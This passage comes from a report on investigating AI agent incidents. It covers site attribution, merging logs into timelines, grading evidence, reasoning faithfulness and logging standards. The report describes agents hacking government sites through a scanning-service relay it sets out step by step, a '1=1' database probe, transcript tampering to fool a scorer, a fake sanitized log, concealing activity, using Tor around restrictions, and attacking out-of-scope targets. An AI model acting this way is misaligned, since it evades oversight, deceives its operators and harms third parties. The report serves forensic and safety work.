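| Researchers cited by Nolan | At least 12 | New sites beyond the German wiki |
| Swarmchasers | At least 14 | Sites with likely agent activity, much of it unconfirmed |
| Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI | 18 | Previously undisclosed sites used between May and July |
| Von Arx's group | 23 | Previously unreported sites with credible finds |

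The lists overlap and use different standards of proof, so their totals should not be added together. Von Arx's group counted 23 credible finds, but by 10 September its report had added only 10 previously undisclosed sites. It is also unclear what counts as one site. Helmut Leitner, a retired developer in Austria, hosts six of the affected wikis, which could count as six sites or one. Nor do the lists always make clear which sites were already known. Reuters includes a hobbyist site about text-editing software among the new discoveries, but if this is Texteditors.org, SiliconANGLE had listed it three days earlier.

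Reuters could not verify every claim, but everyone it spoke to agreed that agents appeared to have been active on more than 10 sites, so that figure is safe to use. Von Arx warned that all the estimates were incomplete.

Far fewer of the sites have a known operator. According to Axios, volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Nobody has published an exact count of the unattributed sites. Some could be attributed to OpenAI through DSEWiki. If a long string firmly ties a site to the wiki's agents, and OpenAI has confirmed that it ran those agents, then OpenAI probably ran the agents on that site too. This conclusion can't be more certain than either of the two steps behind it, so a site linked only by its topic, or by posts that sound like an AI, can't be attributed this way.

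On 23 September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) at Transluce, an AI research organisation, reported on a much larger set of traces in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. They studied urlquery.net, a public service that scans web addresses for security problems, and found 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that potentially came from agents. They attribute "at least some" of the activity to the groups that others had already linked to OpenAI. Their timeline distinguishes higher-confidence evidence from moderate-confidence evidence. They are confident that agent activity dates back to at least 6 March, but describe the November scans only as potential evidence.

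This is better than reporting a single total, because a reader can accept that agents made many of the scans without accepting that OpenAI ran all of them. The earliest scans need particular care because the DSEWiki posts began only in late May, so the wiki has no posts from the same months to compare them with.

### Old accounts, undisclosed agents and imitators

The wiki agents were easier to recognize because they mostly described themselves as agents and used accounts or names with no past. In May 2026, by contrast, an agent appeared to be running a long-standing account at Fedora, a project that produces a version of the Linux operating system, the news site LWN reported. An account's age is normally good evidence that a real person opened it, but another person or an agent may be using it now.

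When an account's behaviour changes, there are at least three possible explanations. The owner may have given an agent access, someone may have stolen the password, or the owner may be writing the posts with help from an AI model. The public posts could look much the same in all three cases. The platform's access logs are more useful, because they may show a new access token or an unfamiliar IP address on the day the behaviour changed. Investigators can also contact the owner, but they should do so by phone or through a colleague who knows the person, because an agent may answer messages sent to the account.

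In February 2026, the software security company Socket described an agent called Kai Gritun. Its GitHub profile did not disclose that it was an AI, but it introduced itself as an autonomous agent in an email to a maintainer. Anyone who saw only the GitHub account could easily have taken it for a keen new programmer. Given the email, the author was most likely an agent, although a person could also pose as one to attract attention.

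Neither the profile nor the email identifies the operator. If a private person runs the agent from a laptop at home, there is no company network to look for and no large group of similar posts to compare, so the useful records are those the platform and email provider hold about the account, such as the IP addresses used to sign in. If the agent sells something, payment records may lead to a person more quickly than anything it has written.

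Imitators become a problem as soon as investigators publish their data. Von Arx and colleagues put theirs online, and Willison converted it into a searchable database. This let volunteers find more sites within hours, but also gave anyone who wanted to fake an OpenAI agent thousands of examples to copy.

The likelihood ratio shows how much copying weakens a phrase as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phrase appears on half of the sites the agents used and on one in 10,000 unrelated sites. The phrase is 5,000 times as likely to appear on a site the agents used as on an unrelated one, so its ratio is 5,000. If pranksters then copy it until it appears on one in 10 unrelated suspicious sites, the ratio falls to 5 and the phrase loses nearly all its value.

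Posts from before 4 September are therefore much easier to attribute than later ones. The date needs to come from the site's server or a public archive. Volunteers' own agents may also make attribution harder, because an AI agent that searches dozens of old wikis for traces leaves entries in the wikis' access logs. Volunteers should record when their agents ran and from which addresses, so that others can exclude those visits.

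Investigators could also hold back a few distinctive phrases, as police sometimes withhold details of a crime to test confessions. A new site containing one of the withheld phrases would be much stronger evidence than one containing only published phrases. If the investigators published a hash of the withheld list with their report, they could later prove they had not written the list to fit a suspect.

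## Combining records into one timeline

Once an investigator has linked an account to an agent, she can compare the operator's transcript with records from GitHub, mail providers and public archives. To combine them into one timeline, she has to work out which records describe the same action and what order the actions happened in.

### Matching records

The safest way to match two records is by a key, a value that appears in both.

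| Key | Records it can join | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Commit hash | Transcript, GitHub, GH Archive, downloaded copies | Anyone can upload a copy of the same commit, so the hash doesn't show who uploaded it |
| Message-ID | Transcript, mail service's log, recipient's mailbox | The sender can choose it and use it twice |
| Request ID or tool-call ID | Logs of two programs that handled the same request | One of the programs may not have saved it |
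| Account name | Transcript, platform, archive | People rename and share accounts |

Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw writes the same tool-call ID to its runtime log and its transcript. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. An investigator has to compare the two before OpenClaw deletes the log.

The records often share no identifier. To match a network log entry to the transcript, for example, the investigator has to rely on the entry's time and address. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a tool that matches commands to processes in a similar way. If the transcript contains the command "python build.py", the tool looks for a Python process that started on the machine within the next three seconds. If it finds exactly one, it links the two and labels the link as inferred. If it finds several, it makes no link.

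Even with this caution, the tool can link a command to the wrong process. In Wong and Chen's tests, it correctly made no link when several processes matched, but it could make a wrong one when the real process was missing from the records and one similar process remained. Such gaps are likely in practice because the tool's portable version checks which processes are running only at intervals, so it can miss short-lived ones. Gaps in GH Archive could cause the same mistake. If the archive lacks the agent's comment but has a stranger's comment from a few seconds later, the stranger's comment will look like the only match.

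### Clocks and order

The first step in ordering events is to convert every time to UTC. GH Archive already uses UTC, and an email header includes the offset from UTC, so 16:07 +0200 is 14:07 UTC. A log in local time without a time zone is harder to use, because two different moments can be labelled 01:30 when clocks go back in autumn.

The clocks may also be wrong. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how intrusion detectors treat time, cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, which found that only about 74% were within 10 seconds of a reference clock. Large platforms probably keep more accurate time today, but agents also use small sites that nobody maintains.

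If the investigator knows the largest possible error of each clock, the times alone prove an order only when

```
difference between the two times > error of clock A + error of clock B
```

Suppose the transcript's clock may be off by up to three seconds and GitHub's by up to one. If an event in the transcript and an event on GitHub are recorded five seconds apart, they certainly happened in the order shown, but if they are recorded only three seconds apart, the order could be the reverse.

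An investigator can prove the order of some events without relying on timestamps. A reply that quotes a message must come after it. A commit must come after its parent because it contains the parent's hash, which nobody can know before the parent exists. For example, if a commit is dated March but its parent contains text from a news story published in July, the March date is false.

A clock that is wrong by a constant amount still puts its own machine's events in the right order, so one correction can fix the whole log. But clocks can drift, and someone may reset them, so the investigator should measure the error at several points during a long run. Consistent times don't prove that a log is genuine, because a forger can make them consistent. Of the 38 papers on intrusion detectors that Heinzl and Nissl audited, 28 treat the records as trustworthy or leave tampering out of scope. None states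 which of its conclusions would still hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged.

### A worked example

In this invented case, an agent has opened a pull request from the account mossfield7 and is trying to get it accepted. The transcript gives a time for each request and each result. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' workloads, reports that the session logs of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also have a time for every event.

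| Source | Time as recorded | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 07:02:05 to 07:02:08, UTC−7 | Agent uploads commit 9c41e07 and GitHub accepts it |
| Network log | 14:05:15 UTC | Agent's machine sends 48 kilobytes to GitHub |
| GH Archive | 14:05:17 UTC | mossfield7 pushes commit 9c41e07 |
| GH Archive | 14:06:30 UTC | Maintainer asks why the change needs internet access |
| Transcript | 07:04:30 to 07:04:32, UTC−7 | Agent emails an answer that quotes the question, with Message-ID c5d209 |
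| Network log | 14:07:41 UTC | Agent's machine sends 5 kilobytes to a mail service |
| Email header | 16:07:45 +0200 | Maintainer's provider receives message c5d209 |
| GH Archive | 14:09:51 UTC | mossfield7 comments "Tests pass, ready to merge" |
| Transcript | 07:08:00 to 07:08:03, UTC−7 | Agent uploads notes.txt to a text-sharing site and gets the result "saved" |

Adding seven hours converts the transcript's times to UTC and puts the email at 14:04:30. The email quotes a question that the maintainer didn't ask until two minutes later, so the transcript's clock must be at least two minutes slow. It can't be more than 3 minutes 15 seconds slow, or the agent would have sent the email after the maintainer's provider received it. Both limits assume that GitHub's and the provider's clocks are right.

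The commit gives a better estimate. GitHub recorded the push at 14:05:17, and the push must have happened between the agent's request and GitHub's reply. The transcript times for these are 14:02:05 and 14:02:08 in UTC.

```
14:05:17 − 14:02:08 = 3 min 9 s   (smallest possible error)
14:05:17 − 14:02:05 = 3 min 12 s  (largest possible error)
```

Adding 3 minutes 10 seconds to each transcript time puts the email at 14:07:40 and the upload of notes.txt at 14:11:10. The network log records the email at 14:07:41, which fits this correction.

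The comment "Tests pass, ready to merge" is missing from the transcript. There are several possible reasons:

- A script that the agent had left running posted the comment.
- The transcript has lost the step, because the container reset or because someone deleted the entry.
- The step is in another transcript. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps separate files for subagents and for some scheduled jobs.
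- Another agent or a person used the account from a different machine.

The network log shows no connection to GitHub at that time, which suggests that the comment came from a different machine. However, some logs list a connection only when it opens, and the agent's machine may have reused one that was already open. GitHub's access log would help most, because it should show the address the comment came from.

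The upload of notes.txt has the opposite problem, because only the transcript contains it. Again there are several possible reasons:

- The upload never happened. The agent may have falsified the result, as OpenAI's agents did in their tests, or a faulty program may have printed "saved" without sending anything.
- The test environment contained an imitation of the site, which received the file.
- The upload happened, but the network log missed it and the page expired before anyone copied it.

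If the network log stopped recording at 14:08, that one fault would explain why it has neither event, so the investigator should first check whether it contains any other traffic from those minutes.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes automating this comparison. Software around the agent's tools keeps logs that the agent can't alter, and a separate program compares them with the agent's own account. The paper treats unmatched entries as a sign of "hidden or fabricated actions", but a lost log entry or an imitation website would cause the same mismatch.

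### Grading the evidence

An investigator can grade each claim in a timeline by how much evidence there is for it. A claim is *confirmed* if at least two independent records show it, *supported* if only one does, and *inferred* if no record shows it directly but the investigator has concluded it from other evidence.

| Claim | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pushed commit 9c41e07 | Confirmed | Transcript and GitHub's event, with the same hash |
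| The agent emailed the maintainer | Confirmed | Transcript and the maintainer's mailbox, with the same Message-ID |
| mossfield7 posted the last comment | Supported | GH Archive |
| The agent wrote that comment | Inferred | The agent had used the same account four minutes earlier |
| The agent uploaded notes.txt | Supported | Transcript |

Grading claims is better than grading records, because the archived comment is good evidence that mossfield7 posted something but much weaker evidence that the agent did. A conclusion that depends on several claims should get the lowest of their grades. ExecWeave, which uses five grades, follows the same rule. Wong and Chen also point out that a grade measures the strength of the evidence, not the seriousness of the act, so a very harmful act may have a low grade.

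The investigator also has to state exactly what each record supports. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned. In the invented case, the network log is evidence that the machine sent something to GitHub, but not that it sent this commit.

Two records are independent if no single error or person could have made both wrong. GH Archive's hourly files and its BigQuery tables are not independent because both come from GitHub's public feed. If one event in 100 in each source is false, two independent sources would both be wrong about the same event only about once in 10,000 events, while two copies of one source would both be wrong once in 100. The second copy is useful only for checking that nobody has altered the first.

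The maintainer's question appears in both GH Archive and the agent's email, but the agent copied it from GitHub's page, so both versions come from GitHub. The question therefore counts only as supported until the maintainer confirms having asked it.

Whether two records are independent also depends on whom the investigator suspects. The investigator can check the transcript against the network log if the agent could alter neither, but not if the operator is under suspicion, because the operator controls both. In Sardianos and colleagues' untested design, a single sealed log is enough to describe what was recorded, but naming a responsible party requires evidence of causation and agreement between records under separate control.

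### How well AI models read logs

Investigators have little choice but to use AI to read long transcripts, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main benchmark for this work, Who&When, built from 184 failed runs by 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each run, a model has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and were at first unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

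In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two box-office rankings. One agent retrieved a correct ranking at step 12, another caused the failure at step 16 by overlooking the film *Demon Slayer*, and the system gave the wrong total at step 19. In 2025, the best method for tracing failures identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs and the responsible step in only 14.2%.

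Results in 2026 are much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the highest step score below. It first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then follows suspected errors along those links. *FALAT* (2026) also searches along the links between steps. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) improves results by filtering out irrelevant parts of the log. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests what current models can do with ordinary prompts.

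| Source | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FALAT* | Short | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| *FALAT* | Long | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | All | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra | Short | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 4.8 | Long | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | All | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long runs, so one long run changes the score for long runs by more than three points. The "long" runs average only 29 steps, and each log is intact and known to contain a failure. A real incident may involve millions of words and a log that someone has altered. Even the best method misses the decisive step in almost half of the runs, so investigators should treat its answers as leads.

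Deng and colleagues also tested their method on 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose creators insert known errors into runs. The method found the right step in 80.3% of them. But these errors seem easier to find. When the same model was just given the whole log and asked for the mistake, it succeeded in 69.7% of the Pro runs, against 17.9% of the original ones.

A model's internal activity may also contain information that its answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small open model. On the short runs, the classifier found the right step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used a model's internal activity and beat the best competing method tested by 5.7 points on short runs and 9.2 on long ones. These methods need a model whose internals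 are accessible, such as an open model. Investigators may prefer an open model anyway, because they can run it on their own machines and keep confidential transcripts there.

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a real investigation, although it uses ordinary security logs rather than agent transcripts. It has 370 cases, built from 56 reconstructed attacks, that vary in which logs are available. Eleven models found enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could establish, but the records cited in their reports supported only 25.0%. An investigator who uses such a model should therefore open every record it cites and check what else it retrieved.

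Published accounts of incidents need checking too. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to compare 253 incident records with the most detailed sources they could open. The comparison led to corrections in 76 records, usually to a number, date or model name, and found another two that conflicted with their sources. One headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

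They also rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, in 108 versions, and reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the versions. In one incident, a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because development work used the same database. Current models given the same setup deleted the live data in about half of the sessions. They never deleted it in 15 control sessions with a separate test database.

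A rerun like this shows that an explanation is plausible, but not that events happened that way. A rerun that leaves different traces doesn't disprove the explanation either, because an agent can carry out the same request in different ways. Gruber and Hilgert found that when they asked OpenClaw to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited its list of periodic tasks.

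## Inferring what the agent knew and intended

A timeline can show that an agent opened a mailbox on Monday and that the mailbox was empty by Wednesday. These facts alone don't establish whether the agent was trying to hide what it had done, and people describing AI incidents often judge this too quickly. The statement "the agent erased the evidence" combines four claims, and each needs its own support.

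| Claim | Evidence it needs | What else could explain the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The record is gone | A trace showing that it once existed | It never existed, or it is now private |
| The agent caused the deletion | A tool call or platform log that ties the deletion to the agent or its script | A moderator, an expiry timer or a container reset |
| The agent chose to delete it | Signs that the agent knew what its action would do and had an alternative | A default setting, or a side effect of something else |
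| The agent chose to delete it in order to hide it from people | Signs that the agent's choice depended on people seeing the record | Fooling an automated scorer, or tidying up |

An investigator can test whether an agent chose an action in order to hide from people by asking whether it would have acted differently had it expected nobody to look. The investigator can collect evidence on this without settling whether an AI model has intentions in the human sense.

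A strong motive to erase activity from a transcript doesn't prove that the agent erased it. Many of the transcripts from OpenAI's tests were missing some activity, and Wijk and colleagues found agents trying to cause such gaps by triggering a container reset. But containers also reset on their own, and the researchers saw no sign that an agent had triggered a reset by 13 July. They might have missed a success, because a reset erases the steps leading up to it. Their confidence that no agent had succeeded rests mostly on the agents' long history of failed attempts.

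METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on one scale for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, and on another for the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Separating them is sensible because an agent can overstep without hiding it, as OpenAI's model did when it opened pull request 287 on a public page. But METR lists erasing evidence as an example of deceptive behaviour, so a rater still has to judge why a record disappeared.

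### Agents on Australian government websites

In late September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government website in June. According to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*, the agent accessed public and non-public health data, and the government was investigating whether other systems had been breached. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that the agent breached a portal run by Services Australia on 18 June while researching public spending on medicines. Cable and colleagues found that agents also targeted the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June.

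The security company Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours examining public traces of such activity from March to September. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, describe how agents that could only fetch pages gave themselves something close to a full web browser:

1. An agent wrote a small program and packed it into a link to httpbin, a testing service that returns the link's contents as a web page.
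2. It had urlquery, the public scanning service, open the link. Urlquery's browser ran the program, which requested data from the target website.
3. The program wrote the data into the page's title, and urlquery recorded the title in its scan report.
4. The agent read the report.

One program downloaded a workbook of monthly prescription data from the Australian institute's pre-production system, where staff test changes before release. It then calculated averages and put "DONE" in front of the results. As far as Majid and colleagues know, all the data obtained from such systems was public.

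Other requests were plainly probes. An attempt on a US Department of Education database added the condition "1=1", which is always true and can make a badly protected database return rows that it should withhold. The researchers found no evidence that this worked, but they could not rule out access to sensitive data because some of the agents' tactics "left records erased or inaccessible".

That phrase describes an effect, but the press presented it as a purpose. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) first says that agents "tried to erase traces of their activity", then reports that Asymmetric could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, quotes Asymmetric's co-founder Pippa Thompson as telling the Financial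 Times only that deliberate concealment was "possible". Smalley adds that no outside expert had yet confirmed the findings.

The suspicion rests largely on two details reported in The Straits Times. Some agents ran searches through private accounts at a website analytics service, so outsiders could not see what they had looked up. Agents also set up temporary email inboxes, one of which would delete itself after 48 hours.

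The temporary inbox is weak evidence of concealment. A timer would have deleted it after 48 hours, and the published accounts don't establish whether the agent chose that period or accepted a default. Such inboxes also have an ordinary use. Majid and colleagues explain that they can receive the emails that confirm a new account, and an agent with no phone number and no human help has few other ways to receive them.

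The private accounts are a little more suspicious, but they too may have had a practical use. Smalley reports that agents used accounts on scanning services to unlock more features. If the "analytics service" was one of these, an agent that only wanted those features would have opened the same account.

There is also evidence that the agents had no general wish to hide. Their main technique put their results in publicly searchable scan reports, and Asymmetric found much of the activity there. But the agents may have changed their approach over six months, so the dates matter. On 19 June, agents on the German wiki noticed that a moderator was deleting their pages. If related agents switched to private accounts soon afterwards, that would be a reason to suspect concealment. If they had been opening such accounts since March, convenience would be the better explanation.

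Someone with access to OpenAI's transcripts could probably answer much of this. The transcripts should show which inboxes the agent considered, what each one offered and whether the agent mentioned the 48 hours.

### Hiding from a scorer and hiding from people

Wijk and colleagues had transcripts, so they could say much more about motive. At least 20% of the agents in their set expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. In every case the researchers saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. One agent considered planting a false log with a "sanitized fake trajectory" for the scorer to find.

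The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning, although anyone who read it would have seen the plan. This fits the stated aim, since an agent worried about a human reader would have had to hide its reasoning too. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents assumed that the scorer would ignore their reasoning. They suggest that OpenAI's general practice of not training on reasoning may have taught the models not to worry about who reads it. In that case, the unaltered reasoning is weaker evidence of whom the agents wanted to fool.

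The finding covers only tampering with transcripts. One of these agents did try to deceive people when it gave its malicious pull request at Hugging Face an inaccurate, harmless-sounding commit message. OpenAI's staff also rely on the scorer, so fooling it would have misled the staff even if no agent had thought about them.

In the UK case, the evidence of deliberate concealment is much stronger. After a public challenge, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and AISI adds that the agent considered adopting a new identity so it could continue. It is less clear whom the agent thought it was deceiving. AISI's analysis gives a "mixed picture" of how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. If it did believe this, it may have thought Demir was a simulated character rather than a real person. The danger to myNetwork's users was the same either way, but the remedy differs.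 An agent that mistakes the real world for a test needs clearer information about its environment. That information would not stop an agent that already knows the setting is real and continues anyway, which is a more serious problem.

The agent's precautions don't settle what it knew or intended. AISI says the agent used Tor to get around network restrictions on GitHub, although using Tor looks like an attempt to stay anonymous. An agent might also cover its tracks in a simulated company network because the exercise can reward stealth.

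It is often easier to establish whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule. OpenAI's agents had instructions to use one specified flaw and a warning that other approaches would fail, and they discussed the restriction at length. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

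AISI's agent had no specific instruction to avoid social engineering or limit its use of the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the agent's behavior, because it behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

### Reasoning traces as evidence of motive

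A reasoning trace is usually better evidence of what an agent knew than of why it acted. One of OpenAI's agents noted that the package store's cache contained paths that other users had fetched, so it knew by then that it was sharing the store.

Motive is harder to infer because a reasoning trace can leave out the real reason for an action. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the considerations that led to the model's answer or action. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to A when the hint was added, the hint had very probably changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

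A model can follow a hint without working anything out, though. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, tested models on tasks hard enough to require written reasoning. The models struggled to keep a forbidden aim out of their traces without substantial help. A plan to create a second account, wait a few minutes and endorse one's own code is closer to these tasks than to a quiz hint. But both studies used models from 2025, and a model that can plan more without writing it down will leave less for an investigator to read.

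The less often models state their motives, the less an investigator can infer from a trace that doesn't mention one. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent deleted a file to hide it from people, and the trace never mentions hiding. Assume also that agents without this motive never mention it.

| How often agents with the motive mention it | Her estimate after finding no mention |
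|---|---|
| 25% | 43% |
| 95% | 5% |

At the lower rate, a trace that states no motive barely changes her mind. Nobody has measured the rate for agents on long real-world tasks, so investigators shouldn't clear an agent just because its trace states no motive.

A stated motive is much more useful, especially if the agent wrote it before acting and then did what it had planned. AISI's agent planned to delay its second comment so that the endorsement would seem independent, and such a specific plan is hard to explain as text that had no bearing on its actions. A reason the agent gives only afterwards is weaker evidence. If an investigator restarts the model and asks why it deleted the file, the answer is weaker still, because the restarted model has no memory of the run and can only interpret whatever transcript it receives, as any other reader would.

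It also matters whose words the investigator is reading. Raw reasoning is the text that the model itself produced. A provider may give its customers only a summary, usually written by another model, and a summary can lose or change a motive. In this invented example, an agent is choosing an inbox:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw | "48h one is fine, only need the code. other site wants phone" |
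| Accurate but incomplete summary | "The model selected a temporary email service." |
| Misleading summary | "The model chose a short-lived inbox to limit its exposure." |

The raw reasoning text includes a practical reason. The first summary omits it, and the second replaces it with one that suggests wrongdoing. An investigator who has only a summary should treat it as a secondhand account of the reasoning and ask the provider for the original text before the retention period ends.

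Raw reasoning can also be hard to understand. When Wijk and colleagues had to paraphrase passages for publication, they put angle brackets around the parts they were unsure how to interpret. A summary without such marks may make the agent seem more decided than it was.

### Running the model again

An investigator can also test a suspected motive by running the same model again under changed conditions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of follow-up work "model forensics" and argues that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. Researchers who have looked into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations, which is a good reason to look for one, but there may not be one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had recognised that they were doing something wrong.

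*Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post from a team at AISI, defines a propensity as what a model will try to do and argues that researchers need to model how AIs make decisions. Because counting bad actions is not enough for this, an experiment has to change something that would matter to the agent only if it had the suspected motive.

For the self-deleting inbox, an investigator could restart the model just before it chose an email service. She would offer it two services that differ only in whether they delete mail after 48 hours, and vary what it hears about who will check its work. The results might look like this:

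| What the agent hears | Runs | Chose the self-deleting inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about checks | 100 | 52 |
| An automated scorer will check its accounts | 100 | 54 |
| Staff will check its accounts | 100 | 81 |

With 100 runs in each group, a gap of more than about 14 points would rarely arise by chance. The scorer therefore makes no clear difference, but the prospect of human checks raises the rate by 29 points. This would be good evidence that the model tends to avoid leaving records for people to find.

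The experiment would not prove why the original agent chose its inbox. Even if that agent had expected staff to check, 52 of the 81 choices in the last group would probably have happened without that prospect. The prospect of checks accounts for only the other 29, or about 36%. So the experiment could show a strong tendency to hide from people even though hiding probably didn't decide this particular choice. To learn more about why the agent made it, the investigator needs evidence from the original run, such as its reasoning trace.

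Recreating the original conditions is also difficult. Websites change, and the model may detect that it is in an experiment and behave differently. Agents can influence one another too. Some of AISI's later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so rerunning each agent alone would miss part of what caused its behavior.

METR published a proposal in July 2026 for investigating AI propensities after incidents. Six of the seven questions that Wijk and colleagues answered at OpenAI have close equivalents in it. OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. The investigation left out three other topics from the proposal:

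- whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour and how to address it

The second of these is hard to study without running the model again, and the researchers couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted research access to it. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but its behaviour can't substitute for that of a different model.

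Without the main model, nobody can test whether the agents would still have tampered if told that the scorer would not read their transcripts. Nor can investigators study the model's internal activity as it decides whether to tamper. These losses may be temporary, because the model was encrypted rather than deleted. OpenAI could let vetted investigators run it in a closed environment if it has also kept the original instructions, tools, settings and container files.

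## Logging standards for AI agents

Investigators of the 2026 incidents had to work with whatever each operator had logged. OpenAI's transcripts, for example, had no timestamps for individual actions. A logging standard would specify what a log must contain so that an outsider could follow the log without the operator's help.

Suppose an agent pushes a bug fix to GitHub. To reconstruct this action, an outsider needs the eight items in this invented entry.

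| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructions | "Fix the failing test. Don't post comments." |
| Model and version | example-model, release of 1 June 2026 |
| Identity | Agent build-helper-4, run by Example Ltd |
| Tool call | Push branch fix-test to GitHub |
| Result | GitHub accepted the push |
| Approval | The engineer on duty allowed the push |
| Time | 14:02:08 UTC |
| Platform's record | Commit 9c41e07, account mossfield7 |

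The last item is easy to leave out because the operator seldom needs it for its own work. But an outsider can use it to find GitHub's record of the push, which the operator can't edit.

### Two proposals at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards, including those for email. Anyone can submit a draft. An individual draft is only its authors' proposal, and it expires after six months unless they renew it. If an IETF working group adopts a draft, the draft's file name changes to begin with "draft-ietf".

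Two drafts deal directly with agent logs. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one short record per event, and *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for the whole conversation. Both reached their second version in August 2026 and are still individual drafts, with an author's name in the file name. Both list "Standards Track" as their intended status, which is only what the authors hope for.

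The IETF has no working group on this subject. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed one to work on linking a user's intent to the agent's permissions and actions across several companies' services. Birkholz was among its supporters. The request has been marked as declined since 6 July 2026. An operator can use either format today, but can't claim to follow an IETF standard by doing so.

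### Agent Audit Trail, field by field

Sharif's records are in JSON, a common text format made up of named fields. Each record must have twelve of them.

| Field | What it holds | What an investigator should know |
|---|---|---|
| record_id, parent_record_id | Labels for this record and the one before it | A missing record leaves a broken link |
| timestamp | Time of the event | It normally comes from the recorder's own clock |
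| agent_id, agent_version | A name for the agent and the version of its software | Neither identifies the model |
| session_id | A label shared by all records of one run | It separates runs by the same agent |
| action_type, action_detail | One of seven types, such as tool call, decision or error, and its details | For a tool call, the details include the tool's name but only a hash of what the agent sent |
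| outcome | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated | "Success" may mean only that the action had permission to go ahead |
| trust_level | Strength of the identity check, from L0 (none) to L4 | The recorder supplies this value |
| prev_hash | Hash of the previous record | It exposes some later edits |
| record_phase | Whether the recorder wrote the record before, during or after the action | The recorder could misstate this |

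Fifteen other fields are optional. One holds the model's name, so a valid log might not show which model was acting. That would have been a serious gap in the Hugging Face case, where the agents ran two models. Another optional field records a person who overrides the agent, but there is no dedicated field for a person who approves an action.

At the two lowest trust levels, the agent may write its own log. From L2 upwards, Sharif recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through. He argues that such a recorder "has no incentive to omit or alter records". That is reasonable for the software, but the operator may own the gateway and have a strong incentive to do either. Another individual draft, *EP Architecture* (2026), makes this point about any log the operator controls.

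The August version added the record_phase field. For high-risk systems, the recorder must now write a record before any action that changes something outside the system, such as sending a message. If the agent's container resets just after the agent posts a comment, a record stored elsewhere would still show that the agent was about to post it.

The field is only a label, though, and the draft's own example misuses it. In the example, a payment agent checks a transfer against a sanctions list. The field marks the record of this check as written before the check, but the record gives the check's duration as 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known until the check was over.

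An outsider could learn little from such a log. In the same example, the agent transfers £500, and the log records the amount, time and outcome, but not the recipient in readable form, the bank's reply or a transaction number. To find the payment in the bank's records, an investigator would have to search by time and amount.

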